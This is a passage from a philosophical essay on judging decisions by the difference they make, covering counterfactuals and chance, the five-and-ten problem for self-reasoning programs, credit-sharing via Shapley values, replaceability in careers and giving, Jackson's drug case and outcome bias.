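Greaves considers three rules for this situation. The lenient rule permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected value on every probability in the range. This gives the agent the same freedom as Sen's advice to take any maximal option, and it permits both donating and keeping the money. The strict rule forbids an option if another has a higher expected value on at least one probability in the range, so it forbids both. The third rule makes it indeterminate which option is permissible. Greaves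 thinks this indeterminacy best explains why such choices are so uncomfortable, but points out that choosing a job or a degree course has the same structure and few people find that deeply troubling.

### Primitive facts about what would have happened

Some philosophers think there is always a fact about what would have happened, even if the world is chancy. Hájek calls them counterfactists. In their view, the coin you didn't bet on would have landed heads or it would have landed tails, and nothing more basic explains which. "Good" and "optimal" then keep their original definitions. Declining the bet had a shortfall of either exactly $30 or zero, though nobody will ever know which.

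The best argument for this view compares counterfactuals with predictions. If I say a coin will land heads, and it does, what I said seems to have been true when I said it, even though the toss was a matter of chance. "Would" is the past tense of "will", so perhaps counterfactuals are predictions from a different starting point. Hájek replies that an ordinary event, the coin landing heads, makes the prediction true, but no such event takes place if nobody tosses the coin. The view also needs an enormous number of basic facts, since there must be a complete history for every way things might have been different.

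As Fred's case shows, a counterfactual can be true in one conversation and false in another. If we evaluate acts by counterfactuals, the value of an untaken option could vary with the conversation, and so could the ranking of the options. Norcross let only the baseline vary, which left the ranking unchanged. Hájek doubts that moral evaluations depend on context as counterfactuals do. We can reduce this variation by always keeping the past as it was, but this doesn't settle how the coin would have landed.

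Whether the counterfactists are right may not matter when choosing. Since they can't know how the coin would land, they have to give each result a probability. With a fair coin, they will value the bet at 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × (−10) = $10, and so will someone who thinks there is no fact to know.

### Short-term effects, chances and degrees of belief

Hájek considers three ways to evaluate untaken options without such facts. One is to count only short-term consequences, described in general terms. For example, if the man had gone to the pub, he would have enjoyed himself for an hour or two. That seems true regardless of exactly how he got there, and we can often know such things. The clinic's figures for days of illness prevented are roughly of this kind. "Good" and "optimal" keep their definitions, but V now excludes everything after a certain time, so an act that is optimal for this month may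 be terrible for the century. Hájek thinks that even these modest counterfactuals are false, since the man might have got into a fight, but he admits that this conflicts with common sense. This approach also fails for the bet and the doomsday device, where the result is both immediate and a matter of chance.

His preferred repair for objective evaluation is to replace counterfactuals with objective chances. An option's value is then the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their chances given that the agent takes the option. The chance of heads given that you accept the bet is 1/2 even if you decline. Accepting was therefore worth $10, and declining had a shortfall of $10, even though neither result would have made you exactly $10 richer. If eight billion people are alive, connecting the doomsday device has an expected change of minus four billion lives. An option is good if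 its average is higher than the baseline's, and optimal if no other option has a higher average.

Chances also make clumsiness less of a problem. Arriving at the pub a millisecond later may change who is born, but it makes almost no difference to the chance that some future child will be a tyrant. Shiller uses two coins to illustrate how such differences fade. One lands heads 98% of the time, and the other lands tails 98% of the time. We make a hundred tosses, starting with either coin and switching to the other whenever a toss goes against the bias of the coin in use. The choice of starting coin almost settles the first toss, but the chance that the last toss lands heads is about 51% if we start with the heads coin and 49% if we start with the tails coin.

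Shiller argues that the effects of routine acts fade in this way because later chance events keep redirecting them. The difference would have to become extremely small, because even a one-in-a-billion increase in the chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people means eight more deaths on average. Shiller estimates that the differences should be far smaller than that because so many futures remain open after any act, but this assumes that those futures resemble a random sample of all the futures that were open before.

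We may also know which of two averages is higher without knowing either of them. Hájek gives the example of a Galton board, on which balls bounce down through rows of pegs and pile up in a bell shape at the bottom. Nobody can predict where one ball will land, but if we release the balls further to the left, the whole pile moves left. He thinks we can similarly be almost certain that donating to Oxfam is better than going on a killing spree. This is persuasive when we know which way an act shifts the chances, but we don't know that for the bednets.

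Philosophers also disagree about whether a deterministic world has any chances. Hájek accepts that a wheel of fortune has a stable chance of stopping on red even if the force of the spin determines the result. Shiller recognises a chance only where the fundamental laws allow more than one result. On Shiller's view, this repair does not work if the world is deterministic.

The last repair uses the agent's own degrees of belief, which exist whether or not the world is chancy. If you believed that the coin had an 80% chance of landing tails, accepting would have an expected value for you of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × (−10) = −$2, so declining would be optimal. "Good" and "optimal" then depend on who is choosing, and absurd beliefs could make almost any act optimal. Hájek therefore wants further constraints on rational belief. One is Lewis's Principal Principle, which implies that if you know the chance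 of heads is 1/2, your degree of belief in heads should also be 1/2. Even with such constraints, a rational person's beliefs may be too imprecise to rank the options in cases like the bednets. Hájek would call this indeterminacy rather than cluelessness, because there is no answer that the person fails to know.

### An agent that knows what it will do

So far the agent has not known in advance which option she would take. If she does know, even a true counterfactual can mislead her. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) describes Simone, who is certain that the laws are deterministic. Someone offers her a bet on H, a statement about the past that she thinks is 99% likely to be true. She wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that H, together with the laws, determines that she will not bet.

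If Simone bets, H must be false and she will lose $10. Yet if she treats H as something her choice can't affect, the bet seems to be worth 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90. Sandgren and Williamson accept that "if I bet, I would win" may well be true, because the most similar world where she bets could be one where H is still true and a small miracle lets her bet. But she can't win without a violation of the actual laws, so they tell her to ignore that outcome and compare losing $10 with losing nothing. If H is true and Simone refuses, refusing has a shortfall of $10,000 by the most-similar-world method, even though advising her to bet would have been foolish.

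Using probabilities instead of counterfactuals creates a different problem. The probability of an outcome given an act is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of the act. If the agent is certain that she won't perform the act, this is zero divided by zero. Hoang (2020) concludes in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* that an agent who is certain of her own decision can't calculate the expected value of the alternative. People are rarely that certain, but a computer program that can reason about its own code might be.

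*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses such a program in the five-and-ten problem. The program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and only the money matters. It looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. If it finds no such proof before its time runs out, it takes the $10. Given enough time, the program takes the $5, even though the procedure looks foolproof.

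In the program's logic, an "if–then" sentence counts as true whenever its first part is false. Let S be the sentence "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose S has a proof. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The program then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The program does not take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well.
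4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The program can prove this about itself by going through steps 1 to 3.
5. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, S is true" can also prove S.
6. So S does have a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5.

S is true, and the proof is valid. The program's mistake is to treat S as information about what would happen if it took the $10. More thinking does not correct the mistake, and the program never takes the $10, so it never finds out what would happen.

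Looking at the most similar world where the program takes the $10 doesn't easily solve this problem. Mathematics determines what given code does with given inputs, so there is no possible world where the same code, run correctly on the same inputs, takes the other bill. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the problem requires reasoning about logical impossibilities, which most existing accounts of counterfactuals can't handle.

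They also consider some practical remedies. If the program looks for the shortest proofs first, it takes the $10 in this simple case, but in a more complicated environment the misleading proof may be the shortest. Making the program uncertain about its own behaviour avoids the division by zero, but the resulting predictions may still be absurd. Suppose the program is confident that it will go left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It will then associate going right with being damaged, and may avoid the right-hand path for that reason alone.

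A better remedy is to make the program occasionally choose at random, in a way that it can't predict. It will then sometimes take the $10 and learn what happens. But an act can have different results as a rare accident than as the agent's normal behaviour. For example, suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its code. A random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, but if the agent normally stole things, the interviewer would see this and not hire it.

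Hoang proves that no way of deciding can guarantee that the agent will expect her own choice to be the best one. In the proof, a predictor knows how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each of n boxes. He puts a prize in the first box that she gives a probability of 1/n or less. At least one such box must exist, since the probabilities add up to 1. If there are four boxes with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the prize is in the third, so she is 80% sure that she will choose an empty box. If she became confident that she would choose the third box, the predictor would put the prize in a different one.

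An observer can still easily evaluate the program that takes the $5. The rules of the problem set what each bill pays, so the program's choice is $5 short of optimal. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an observer can imagine putting a different program in the same situation, which already separates the agent from the rest of the world. The program has to reason about its options from inside the world, without that separation. People take the $10 anyway, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that they don't yet understand how.

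## Dividing a change among several agents

A machine has caught a worker's sleeve, and two colleagues, Ann and Ben, each hit an emergency stop at the same moment. If Ann had done nothing, Ben would still have saved the worker, so her decision brings about a change of zero. The same is true of Ben's decision. Yet the worker would have died if they had both done nothing. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

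### Causing a result without making a difference

It would be strange to deny that Ann and Ben caused the rescue, but the fact that an act would cause a good result is not always a reason to do it. In 2023 the philosopher Brian Hedden used this point against causal decision theory, a leading account of rational choice. He took the theory to judge acts by what they are likely to cause, and proposed judging them instead by what would happen if the agent did them. Gallow replies in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that causal decision theory already does this. Hedden and Gallow disagree about three kinds of case.

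One case is overdetermination. Suppose you want a window broken, don't care how, and someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw one too, your rock will knock theirs aside and break the window instead. A broken window is worth 10 to you, and the effort of throwing is worth -1. Your throw would cause something worth 10, but you would end up with 9, rather than the 10 you would get by not throwing, so you shouldn't throw. Hedden accepts that every existing version of causal decision theory gives this advice, but he thinks it departs from the theory's guiding idea.

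In another kind of case, you value an act for itself. Before dinner you can go for a walk or sit at home, and you care only about walking and about whether dessert is cake or jello, which your choice doesn't affect. An act does not cause itself, so Hedden suggests that causal decision theory ignores the value of the walk. Gallow answers that the theory adds up the values of whole outcomes, which include the act. If walking and cake are worth 2 each and cake is 50% likely, walking has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and sitting at home has 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

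In the last case, you must take one of two bets on Q, the statement that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together guarantee that you take bet A. Bet A wins $1 if Q is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet B wins $10 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. You are almost certain that the laws are deterministic, so you expect to win $1 if you take A. If you take B, Q is false and you lose $1. But the past and the laws seem to be outside your control, and B appears to pay $9 more than A whether Q is true or false. Hedden concludes that causal decision theory recommends B.

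Gallow points out that you can't take B while Q is true, so B is not better in both cases. The theory's recommendation depends on how we imagine the bet you don't take. If we imagine it as Dorr does, with a slightly different past, you should take A. If we use Lewis's small miracle, the answer depends on p, your probability that you will take A. Bet A is then worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10 on average, and B is worth −1, so A is better only if p is above 9/11. It is odd for the advice to depend on what you expect to do, but Hedden's theory gives the same advice if it uses the same counterfactuals.

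Gallow thinks the word "causal" creates the confusion. Your throw would cause the window to break, but whether you throw does not affect whether it breaks. Gallow argues that the theory's founders, including Stalnaker and Lewis, were mostly concerned with what an agent can affect, and that they all stated or accepted counterfactual versions of the theory. What an act causes matters more for responsibility. If your rock breaks the window, you should pay for the repair, even though the window would have broken anyway. Whichever name is better for the theory, Hedden and Gallow agree that you should choose by the difference an act makes, which change and shortfall measure.

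### Two optimal decisions with a poor result

The difference each decision makes does not determine how well the agents do as a group. *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (Regan, 1980) shows this with two agents, Whiff and Poof. Each can leave a button alone (A) or push it (B), and neither can influence the other. The value of the outcome depends on what both do.

| | Poof does A | Poof does B |
|---|---|---|
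| Whiff does A | 6 | 0 |
| Whiff does B | 0 | 10 |

Suppose Whiff and Poof both do A. If Whiff alone had done B, the value would have been 0 instead of 6, so his decision is optimal. Poof's decision is optimal for the same reason. Each has a shortfall of zero, but the pair is 4 short of the 10 they could have reached by both doing B.

If the pair reaches the best possible combination, each agent's decision is optimal given the other's, because otherwise one of them could have produced a better result by acting differently. Optimal decisions by every agent are therefore necessary for the best joint result but don't guarantee it.

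Regan argues that the rule that each agent should do what is best given the other's act doesn't imply that both will do B. If Poof does A for whatever reason, Whiff should do A as well. Regan is replying to the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who argued that rational, well-meaning agents who understood such a situation would both do B without having to communicate.

In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) finds the case less troubling in practice. If Whiff thinks Poof is equally likely to do either, B is worth 5 on average and A is worth 3. A becomes the better choice only if Whiff is more than 62.5% confident that Poof will do A. That could happen if, for instance, a joker has convinced each of them that the other will do A, but then the joker is to blame for the poor result.

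In Regan's own solution, each agent first finds out who else is willing and able to cooperate, then does his part in the best plan for that group, given what everyone outside it will do. If Whiff and Poof both follow this procedure, they both do B. If Poof is uncooperative and does A, Whiff does A too. This procedure risks circularity, since each may be waiting to learn whether the other is cooperating. Regan argues that the theory avoids this problem, but according to Parfit he concedes that it can't fully explain how the agents manage to cooperate.

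### What people do together

Parfit had earlier proposed assessing groups directly. In a case from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two men shoot someone at the same time, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes things worse for the victim given the other, so if we consider only the effects of single acts, neither man seems to have acted wrongly. Parfit suggested that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Compared with neither man shooting, the pair's change is one life lost.

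The difficulty is deciding who belongs to the group. The victim would also have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with the death. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. He saw that this definition needs more work when more people act than are needed. Suppose five people stand on a platform to raise a lift carrying a hundred trapped miners, and the weight of four would have been enough. The miners would have died if any two of the five had stayed away. Each of the ten possible pairs is therefore a smallest group, and none of them is the group of five that saved the miners.

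By 1988 Parfit thought his appeal to groups had been a mistake. To define a group, we often have to know already which people's acts had real effects, so we might as well appeal to those effects. He now held that, judged by results, the gunmen act wrongly together but neither acts wrongly individually. We can still blame each of them for what he intended. Parfit similarly says that in Regan's case each agent acts rightly in doing A, but the two together act wrongly. These judgments are consistent, just as people can be weak individually but strong together.

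One could object that a verdict on the pair is useless because it doesn't tell Whiff or Poof what to do. Parfit accepts that it doesn't, since only individuals make decisions, but he thinks each agent's best estimate of what the other will do is enough guidance. Hayward (2023) disagrees in *Doing Our "Best"?*, arguing that altruists who each do what seems best individually often achieve less than they would by acting on "team-reasons", and that individual reasons and team-reasons are both fundamental. He also points out that an agent's options depend on what other people will do, which depends partly on what those people think they ought to do.

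We can measure the decisions without settling this. The pair can choose among four combinations of acts, but each member, given what the other does, can choose between only two acts. The pair can therefore have a shortfall of 4 while each member has a shortfall of zero.

### Crediting 100 units to two agents

People often want to know how much of a joint result to credit to each contributor. An agent's counterfactual contribution is the difference between the actual result and what the result would have been without that agent. If Ann and Ben together produce a benefit of 100 units, Ann's counterfactual contribution is 100 minus the benefit there would have been without her.

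| | Both are needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Value if neither contributes | 0 | 0 |
| Value if only one contributes | 0 | 100 |
| Value if both contribute | 100 | 100 |
| Each one's counterfactual contribution | 100 | 0 |
| Sum of these contributions | 200 | 0 |
| Each one's Shapley value | 50 | 50 |

The counterfactual contributions correctly measure what would have been lost without Ann or without Ben, but they don't add up to the benefit. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each invented. If each would have invented it without the other, neither made a difference to whether we have it.

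The Shapley value, a concept from the theory of cooperative games, always adds up. To calculate it, imagine the contributors joining one at a time. Note how much each adds to the value on joining, and take the average over all possible orders. With two people there are two orders, so

Ann's share = ½ × [V(Ann alone) − V(nobody)] + ½ × [V(both) − V(Ben alone)].

If both are needed, this is ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50. If either suffices, it is ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50.

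The Shapley value also gives equal shares to interchangeable contributors and nothing to someone who never adds anything. It is the only rule that meets all these conditions and makes a person's shares in two separate projects add up to her share in both projects taken together.

Sharing credit in this way prevents double counting. Suppose four organisations each contribute $5,000 to save one person's life, and all four contributions are needed. Each can truthfully say that the person would have died without its $5,000, but saving another life in the same way would cost $20,000. If each counts only its Shapley value, a quarter of a life, all four would report a cost of $20,000 per life.

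But the shares depend on how we count the contributors. In another of Sempere's examples, with made-up figures, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders raise this to 3.5 million. The extra 500,000 vaccinations need both the government and the charity, so the charity gets credit for 250,000. If we instead count the government as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets only an eleventh of the 500,000, or about 45,000, even though its reminders have the same effect.

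### Why a share of the credit can mislead

Sempere also recommends using the Shapley value to guide choices. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to donate. Project P costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If both donate to P, each has a counterfactual contribution of 15. If Alice funds Q and Bob funds R, each has a counterfactual contribution of only 10, although together they do 20 units of good instead of 15. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each if they fund P and 10 each if they fund Q and R, so the Shapley value favours the better plan.

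This is Regan's case with different numbers, assuming that half the money for P achieves nothing. If Bob is going to fund R, Alice would waste her money on P, so she will choose Q if she compares outcomes. But if Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards P, Alice should pay the rest, because that does 15 units of good and funding Q would do only 10. If she instead compared her share of the good, 7.5 units from P and 10 from Q, she would choose Q and make the outcome 5 units worse.

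Parfit used the trapped miners to make this point about equal shares. Four people are enough to save all hundred miners, and you could save others elsewhere on your own. The table compares two cases, one where four other people will go to the miners and one where only three will. The Shapley value also divides the miners' rescue equally among those who take part, because they are interchangeable.

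| | Your share | Others' shares | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four others go, and you join them | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Four others go, and you save 10 people elsewhere | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Three others go, and you join them | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Three others go, and you save 50 people elsewhere | 50 | 0 | 50 |

If you try to maximise your own share, you will join the four who don't need you, and ten people will die needlessly. You will also abandon the three who do need you, and fifty people will die as a result. Maximising your own share goes wrong because your choice also changes the other people's shares. If we include those changes, we get the difference in the total number of lives saved, and no longer need the shares.

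A defender of the Shapley value could include what you would achieve on your own. When only three others are available, you add 50 lives by joining first, second or third, because you could save 50 people elsewhere, and 100 by joining last. Your Shapley value is then (3 × 50 + 100)/4 = 62.5, which is more than the 50 lives you would save by leaving. This gives the right answer, but only because we have already worked out that the best plan for all four of you is to save the miners. Once we know that, we know what you should do without calculating any shares.

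When contributions simply add up, an agent's share equals the difference she makes, so it is an equally good guide to her decision. In another of Parfit's cases, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, which will carry it to a thousand thirsty men. Each donor gives each man only a thousandth of a pint, perhaps too little to notice, but she gives a pint in total. Her share of the water is also a pint. But if the cart is already full, adding another pint only makes a pint overflow. A latecomer who knows this has no reason to add hers, even though doing so might earn her a share of the credit.

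### When someone else would have done it

Suppose you can save either J's life or K's arm, and you know that someone else will save J if you don't. Parfit argues that you should save K's arm, because J will live whichever you choose.

The same reasoning applies to jobs. Suppose three equally good applicants, who would otherwise be idle, compete for a post that does 100 units of good. The Shapley value assigns 75 units to the organisation and about 8.3 to each applicant. If one of them could do 5 units of good elsewhere, she should do that, even though 5 is less than her share of 8.3, because another applicant will fill the post and the total will be 105.

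This consideration is known as replaceability. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours illustrates it with a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. If someone else would have taken the job, her decision to become a surgeon saves fewer than a hundred lives. But 80,000 Hours now gives the idea less weight than it once did, partly because a skilled job often stays empty when someone turns it down. If the surgeon's job would have stayed empty, her decision may save the full hundred.

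Even if someone else would have filled a worker's job, the difference she makes depends on what that person does instead. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd 2012) criticises the simple comparison between a worker and her replacement because one replacement leads to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you can take a surgeon's post or do other work that saves 10 lives. If you took the post, the runner-up, Carla, would go to a second hospital and displace Dan, who would move to a teaching post that would otherwise stay empty.

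| | Lives saved if you take the post | Lives saved if you don't |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 100 (you) | 95 (Carla) |
| Second hospital | 90 (Carla) | 80 (Dan) |
| Teaching post | 3 (Dan) | 0 (nobody) |
| Your other work | 0 | 10 (you) |
| Total | 193 | 185 |

Taking the post saves 8 more lives over the whole chain. It looks bad if we compare you only with Carla at the first hospital, because you save 5 more lives there but give up 10 elsewhere. *Replaceability with differing priorities* writes the effect of such a chain as a sum of differences, one for each post that changes hands.

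Funders respond to one another in similar ways, so a donation can be worth more or less than its face value. Sempere considers a charity that spends $1 million on bednets. If a government would otherwise have spent $500,000 on the same nets, and now spends it on something half as valuable, the charity's change is worth 1,000,000 − 500,000 + 250,000 = $750,000 of nets. If the charity's commitment instead attracts $400,000 from a foundation that would have spent it on something half as valuable, the change is worth 1,000,000 + 400,000 − 200,000 = $1.2 million.

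To rank the agent's options, we have to include these responses in the value of each one. In the earlier comparison with the agent's absence, Back-Up took over the controls only in the baseline. But Carla and the foundation act differently depending on what the agent chooses, so their responses don't cancel out when we compare her options.

Replaceability is more contentious when the work is harmful. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, MacAskill (2014) uses it to argue that a person may do more good by taking a lucrative but morally controversial job and giving the money away. He also considers objections based on harm and personal integrity. A critic writing for the Oxford Uehiro Centre objects that people in the mortgage securitisation industry would have to give away more than they earned to undo the harm they caused.

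That is a claim about everyone in the industry together. It could be true even if the harm would have been just as great without any single one of them, as with the two gunmen, so it doesn't show that one more altruistic banker makes things worse. But replaceability doesn't settle who is responsible for the harm either. Wu and Gerstenberg, in *If not me, then who?*, study how people judge responsibility, using a model that estimates how likely the outcome was to differ if someone else had taken the person's place. For the banker still deciding whether to take the job, a lot depends on whether anyone else would take it and how much harm that person would do.

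## Judging a decision by its result or by what could be known

The banker can only guess who else would take the job and what that person would do. Even a reasonable guess may be wrong, so the change a decision actually brings about can differ from the expected change, which depends on the probabilities that the evidence supported when the agent chose.

The expected change and the actual change can differ in sign. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $1 and has one chance in a million of paying $1,000. Buying it is a bad decision on the evidence, because the expected change is almost −$1, but the winner's actual change is +$999. "Optimal" also has two meanings, because the option with the best result may not be the one with the highest expected change.

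### A drug that is certain not to be the best

*Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) gives the best-known case. Jill is a doctor, and her patient John has a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which.

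Suppose the baseline of no treatment has a value of 0, relief +6, a complete cure +10 and death −100. Suppose also that A is certain to bring relief, and that B and C are equally likely to be the cure.

| Drug | Change if B is the cure | Change if C is the cure | Expected change | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | +6 | +6 | 4 |
| B | +10 | −100 | −45 | 55 |
| C | −100 | +10 | −45 | 55 |

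Jill can be certain that prescribing A is good but not in fact optimal, because the change from one of the other drugs would be 4 higher. Yet A has by far the highest expected change, and Jackson concludes that she ought to prescribe it.

She also shouldn't choose a drug just because it is the most likely to be optimal in fact. Suppose new evidence makes her 90% sure that B is the cure, and therefore the best drug, while A still has no chance of being the best. B's expected change is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, which is 7 below A's. B's expected change exceeds A's only when she is more than about 96% sure that B is the cure.

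The last column averages the shortfall over the two possibilities. B, for example, has a shortfall of 0 if it is the cure and 110 if it is the poison, for an average of 55. The expected change and the expected shortfall add up to 10 for every drug, just as change and shortfall added up to 70 for every option at the clinic, so Jill would choose the same drug using either one.

*The Case of the Miners* (Andrić 2013) discusses a case of Parfit's with the same structure. Flood water threatens ten miners, who are all in one of two shafts, and the rescuers don't know which. They have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten miners live. If they block the wrong one, all ten drown, and if they block neither, one drowns. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five on average. Blocking neither saves nine, although the rescuers know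 that blocking the right shaft would save all ten.

### Which verdict should guide the choice

Philosophers disagree about whether Jill does the right thing in prescribing A. Mason (2013) distinguishes three positions in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. Objectivists think the right act is the one that would in fact have the best consequences. Prospectivists think it is the one with the best prospects, which usually means the highest expected value. Subjectivists think it depends on what the agent actually believes.

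Objectivists seem committed to saying that Jill acts wrongly, and some accept this. Fred Feldman described a similar case in 1986 and insisted that the right act was the one that would in fact be best. Graham (2021), in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, tentatively defends objectivism. But according to *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), a blog post replying to him, Graham thinks a conscientious person would choose the safe option, committing a minor wrong to avoid the risk of a much graver one. If the gravity of a wrong is proportional to the shortfall, this amounts to minimising the expected shortfall. Graham and Jackson would then give Jill the same advice and disagree only about whether to call her act wrong.

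One of Graham's arguments for objectivism concerns advice. Suppose I have promised Kenneth to turn on a light at 6 p.m., and all my evidence indicates that it is not yet 6. You know that it is 6, and you tell me that I am obliged to turn on the light. What you say seems true, although my own evidence doesn't support it. Mason replies that you are really telling me what your evidence supports. If a well-informed colleague told Jill to prescribe B, Jill would ask what the colleague knew rather than contradict her or simply obey.

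*What's at Stake* adds that people with incomplete information also say "ought" when they give advice. Suppose the colleague's evidence makes B 98% likely to be the cure. On that evidence, B has an expected change of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8, so she will tell Jill that she ought to prescribe it. Her advice is sensible, but if C is in fact the cure, following it will kill the patient. The way people give advice therefore doesn't favour the objectivist, since advisers base "ought" on whatever evidence they have.

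The post also argues that a conscientious person doesn't ultimately care about avoiding wrongdoing. Suppose, with invented values, that you will soon be able to help someone a lot (10), a little (4) or not at all (0), and you expect to help a little. If you lost the first two options through no fault of your own, you would no longer do anything wrong. Your shortfall would drop from 6 to 0, but the person would be 4 worse off. Nobody who cared about that person would welcome this. A small shortfall is worth wanting only if it comes from choosing well among a fixed set of options.

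Prospectivists often argue that a moral theory should be able to guide people, and that "do what will in fact be best" gives Jill no guidance. *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (Feldman 2006) answers that expected value is even harder to work out than actual value. A real doctor in the United States could prescribe any of at least 24,000 drugs, in many doses and combinations. Each prescription has thousands of possible outcomes, and she would need a value and a probability for every one. The paper makes the same objection to those who keep actual value as the criterion of rightness and recommend expected value only as a decision procedure.

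This is a fair reply to anyone who demands the full calculation, but Jill can rank her three drugs without it. Even if John's death counted as 0 instead of −100, drug B would average only 5, less than A's 6, so any reasonable value for his death leads to the same choice. She still has to leave out most of the outcomes on Feldman's list, including the remote effects that raise the problem of cluelessness.

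A more serious difficulty is that the expected change depends on whose probabilities we use. Mason adapts an example from Holly Smith to show this. Suppose a patient will probably lose a foot if he is given treatment E, while one of treatments F and G will cure him and the other will kill him. A reasonable doctor could work out from the evidence which is the cure, but Jill, who is treating him, can't, and she knows she can't. By the reasonable doctor's probabilities, the best treatment is whichever of F and G the evidence shows to be the cure. But Jill would be reckless to pick either of them, so she should choose E, even though she knows it isn't the best treatment by that standard.

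Mason favours the standard of what a reasonable agent would believe, because the agent's actual beliefs might be crazy and perfect rationality is too much to ask of anyone. She accepts that this standard can't always guide people who are less than reasonable, but defends it with the case of Jill and John. It seems obvious that Jill shouldn't risk killing John, and Mason takes this to show that whether an act is morally wrong depends partly on its risks. But an objectivist like Graham can agree about the risk and still use "wrong" for any act that is not in fact the best.

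We can keep both verdicts on a decision and use them for different purposes. Only the expected change can guide a choice, because the actual change isn't known yet. When we assess the choice afterwards, which measure to use depends on what we want to know. Mason imagines Jill discovering that the patient's blood type determines which drug is the cure. Jill can then say that prescribing B would have been right, meaning that this is what to do next time. Her patient can still say that she was right to prescribe A, meaning that she is a doctor to trust.

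### Quality at the time of the decision

Decision analysts, who help people and organisations with difficult choices, usually judge a decision without considering its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the analyst Ward Edwards, who called a decision a bet that we should judge by the stakes and the odds. On this view, a decision's quality depends on the options the agent considered, the information she gathered and how well she reasoned from it.

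The National Academies' *What Makes a Good Decision?* (2026), part of a guide that draws on the experience of transport officials, takes the same approach. It lists four features of a good decision. The decision fits the facts, fits the values of the person or organisation making it, is practical, and leaves room to change course when circumstances change. Being practical includes coming at the right time and being acceptable to the people whose support the decision needs. Poker players use the word "resulting" for the mistake of judging a play by whether it won the hand.

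The guide describes the correct decision in poker as the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that probability is only 51%. This is true only when the stakes are the same for every option. A 51% chance of winning $10 with a 49% chance of losing $100 has an expected change of −$43.90, so anyone who can refuse the bet should. Jill faces the same problem when she is 90% sure of B.

The analysts' idea of quality seems to cover how the agent arrived at her options and evidence, as well as the expected change. We can treat the search for options and evidence as a separate decision. Suppose Jill could order a test that shows which drug is the cure. With the test she would bring about a change of +10, and without it +6, so the test is worth up to 4. If ordering it would reduce the change by 1 and she doesn't order it, A is still the best of the three drugs on her evidence, but her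 earlier decision to skip the test had an expected shortfall of 3.

The calculation can also include how practical a plan is and whether the agent could change course. A plan's expected change is lower if staff would refuse to carry it out, and higher if the agent could abandon it when it was failing. Values, however, determine the standard by which we measure the change.

### What results can teach

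Results are relevant to judging decisions; otherwise, there would be little point in holding inquiries after accidents. Baron and Hershey give two good reasons for considering them.

The first reason to consider the result is that we often don't know what the decision-maker knew. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all surgeons select their patients carefully and lose 5% of them, while the other half are careless and lose 20%. If all we know about a surgeon is that a patient died, the probability that she is careless rises from 50% to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05) = 80%. If the patient survived, the probability that she is careful rises only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. A single bad result is much more informative here than a single good one. This fits Baron and Hershey's observation that we don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well.

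The second reason is that results can improve our estimates for similar decisions in future. If you don't know what proportion of a deck is red, you learn something about it by drawing a red card. You learn nothing from the draw if you already know that half the cards are red and you put each card back and reshuffle.

Neither reason applies when we know everything the decision-maker knew and are judging only that decision. If we watched the surgeon examine her patient and saw that she was careful, his death is not evidence that she was careless. Outcome bias is the tendency to let the result affect our judgment of a decision even in cases like this.

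### Experiments on outcome bias

Outcome bias is easy to confuse with hindsight bias, which Fischhoff demonstrated in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. People who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it was beforehand. They might then condemn a decision because its bad result now seems to have been predictable. Baron and Hershey told their subjects the probabilities to test whether results affect people's judgments even when the probabilities are fixed.

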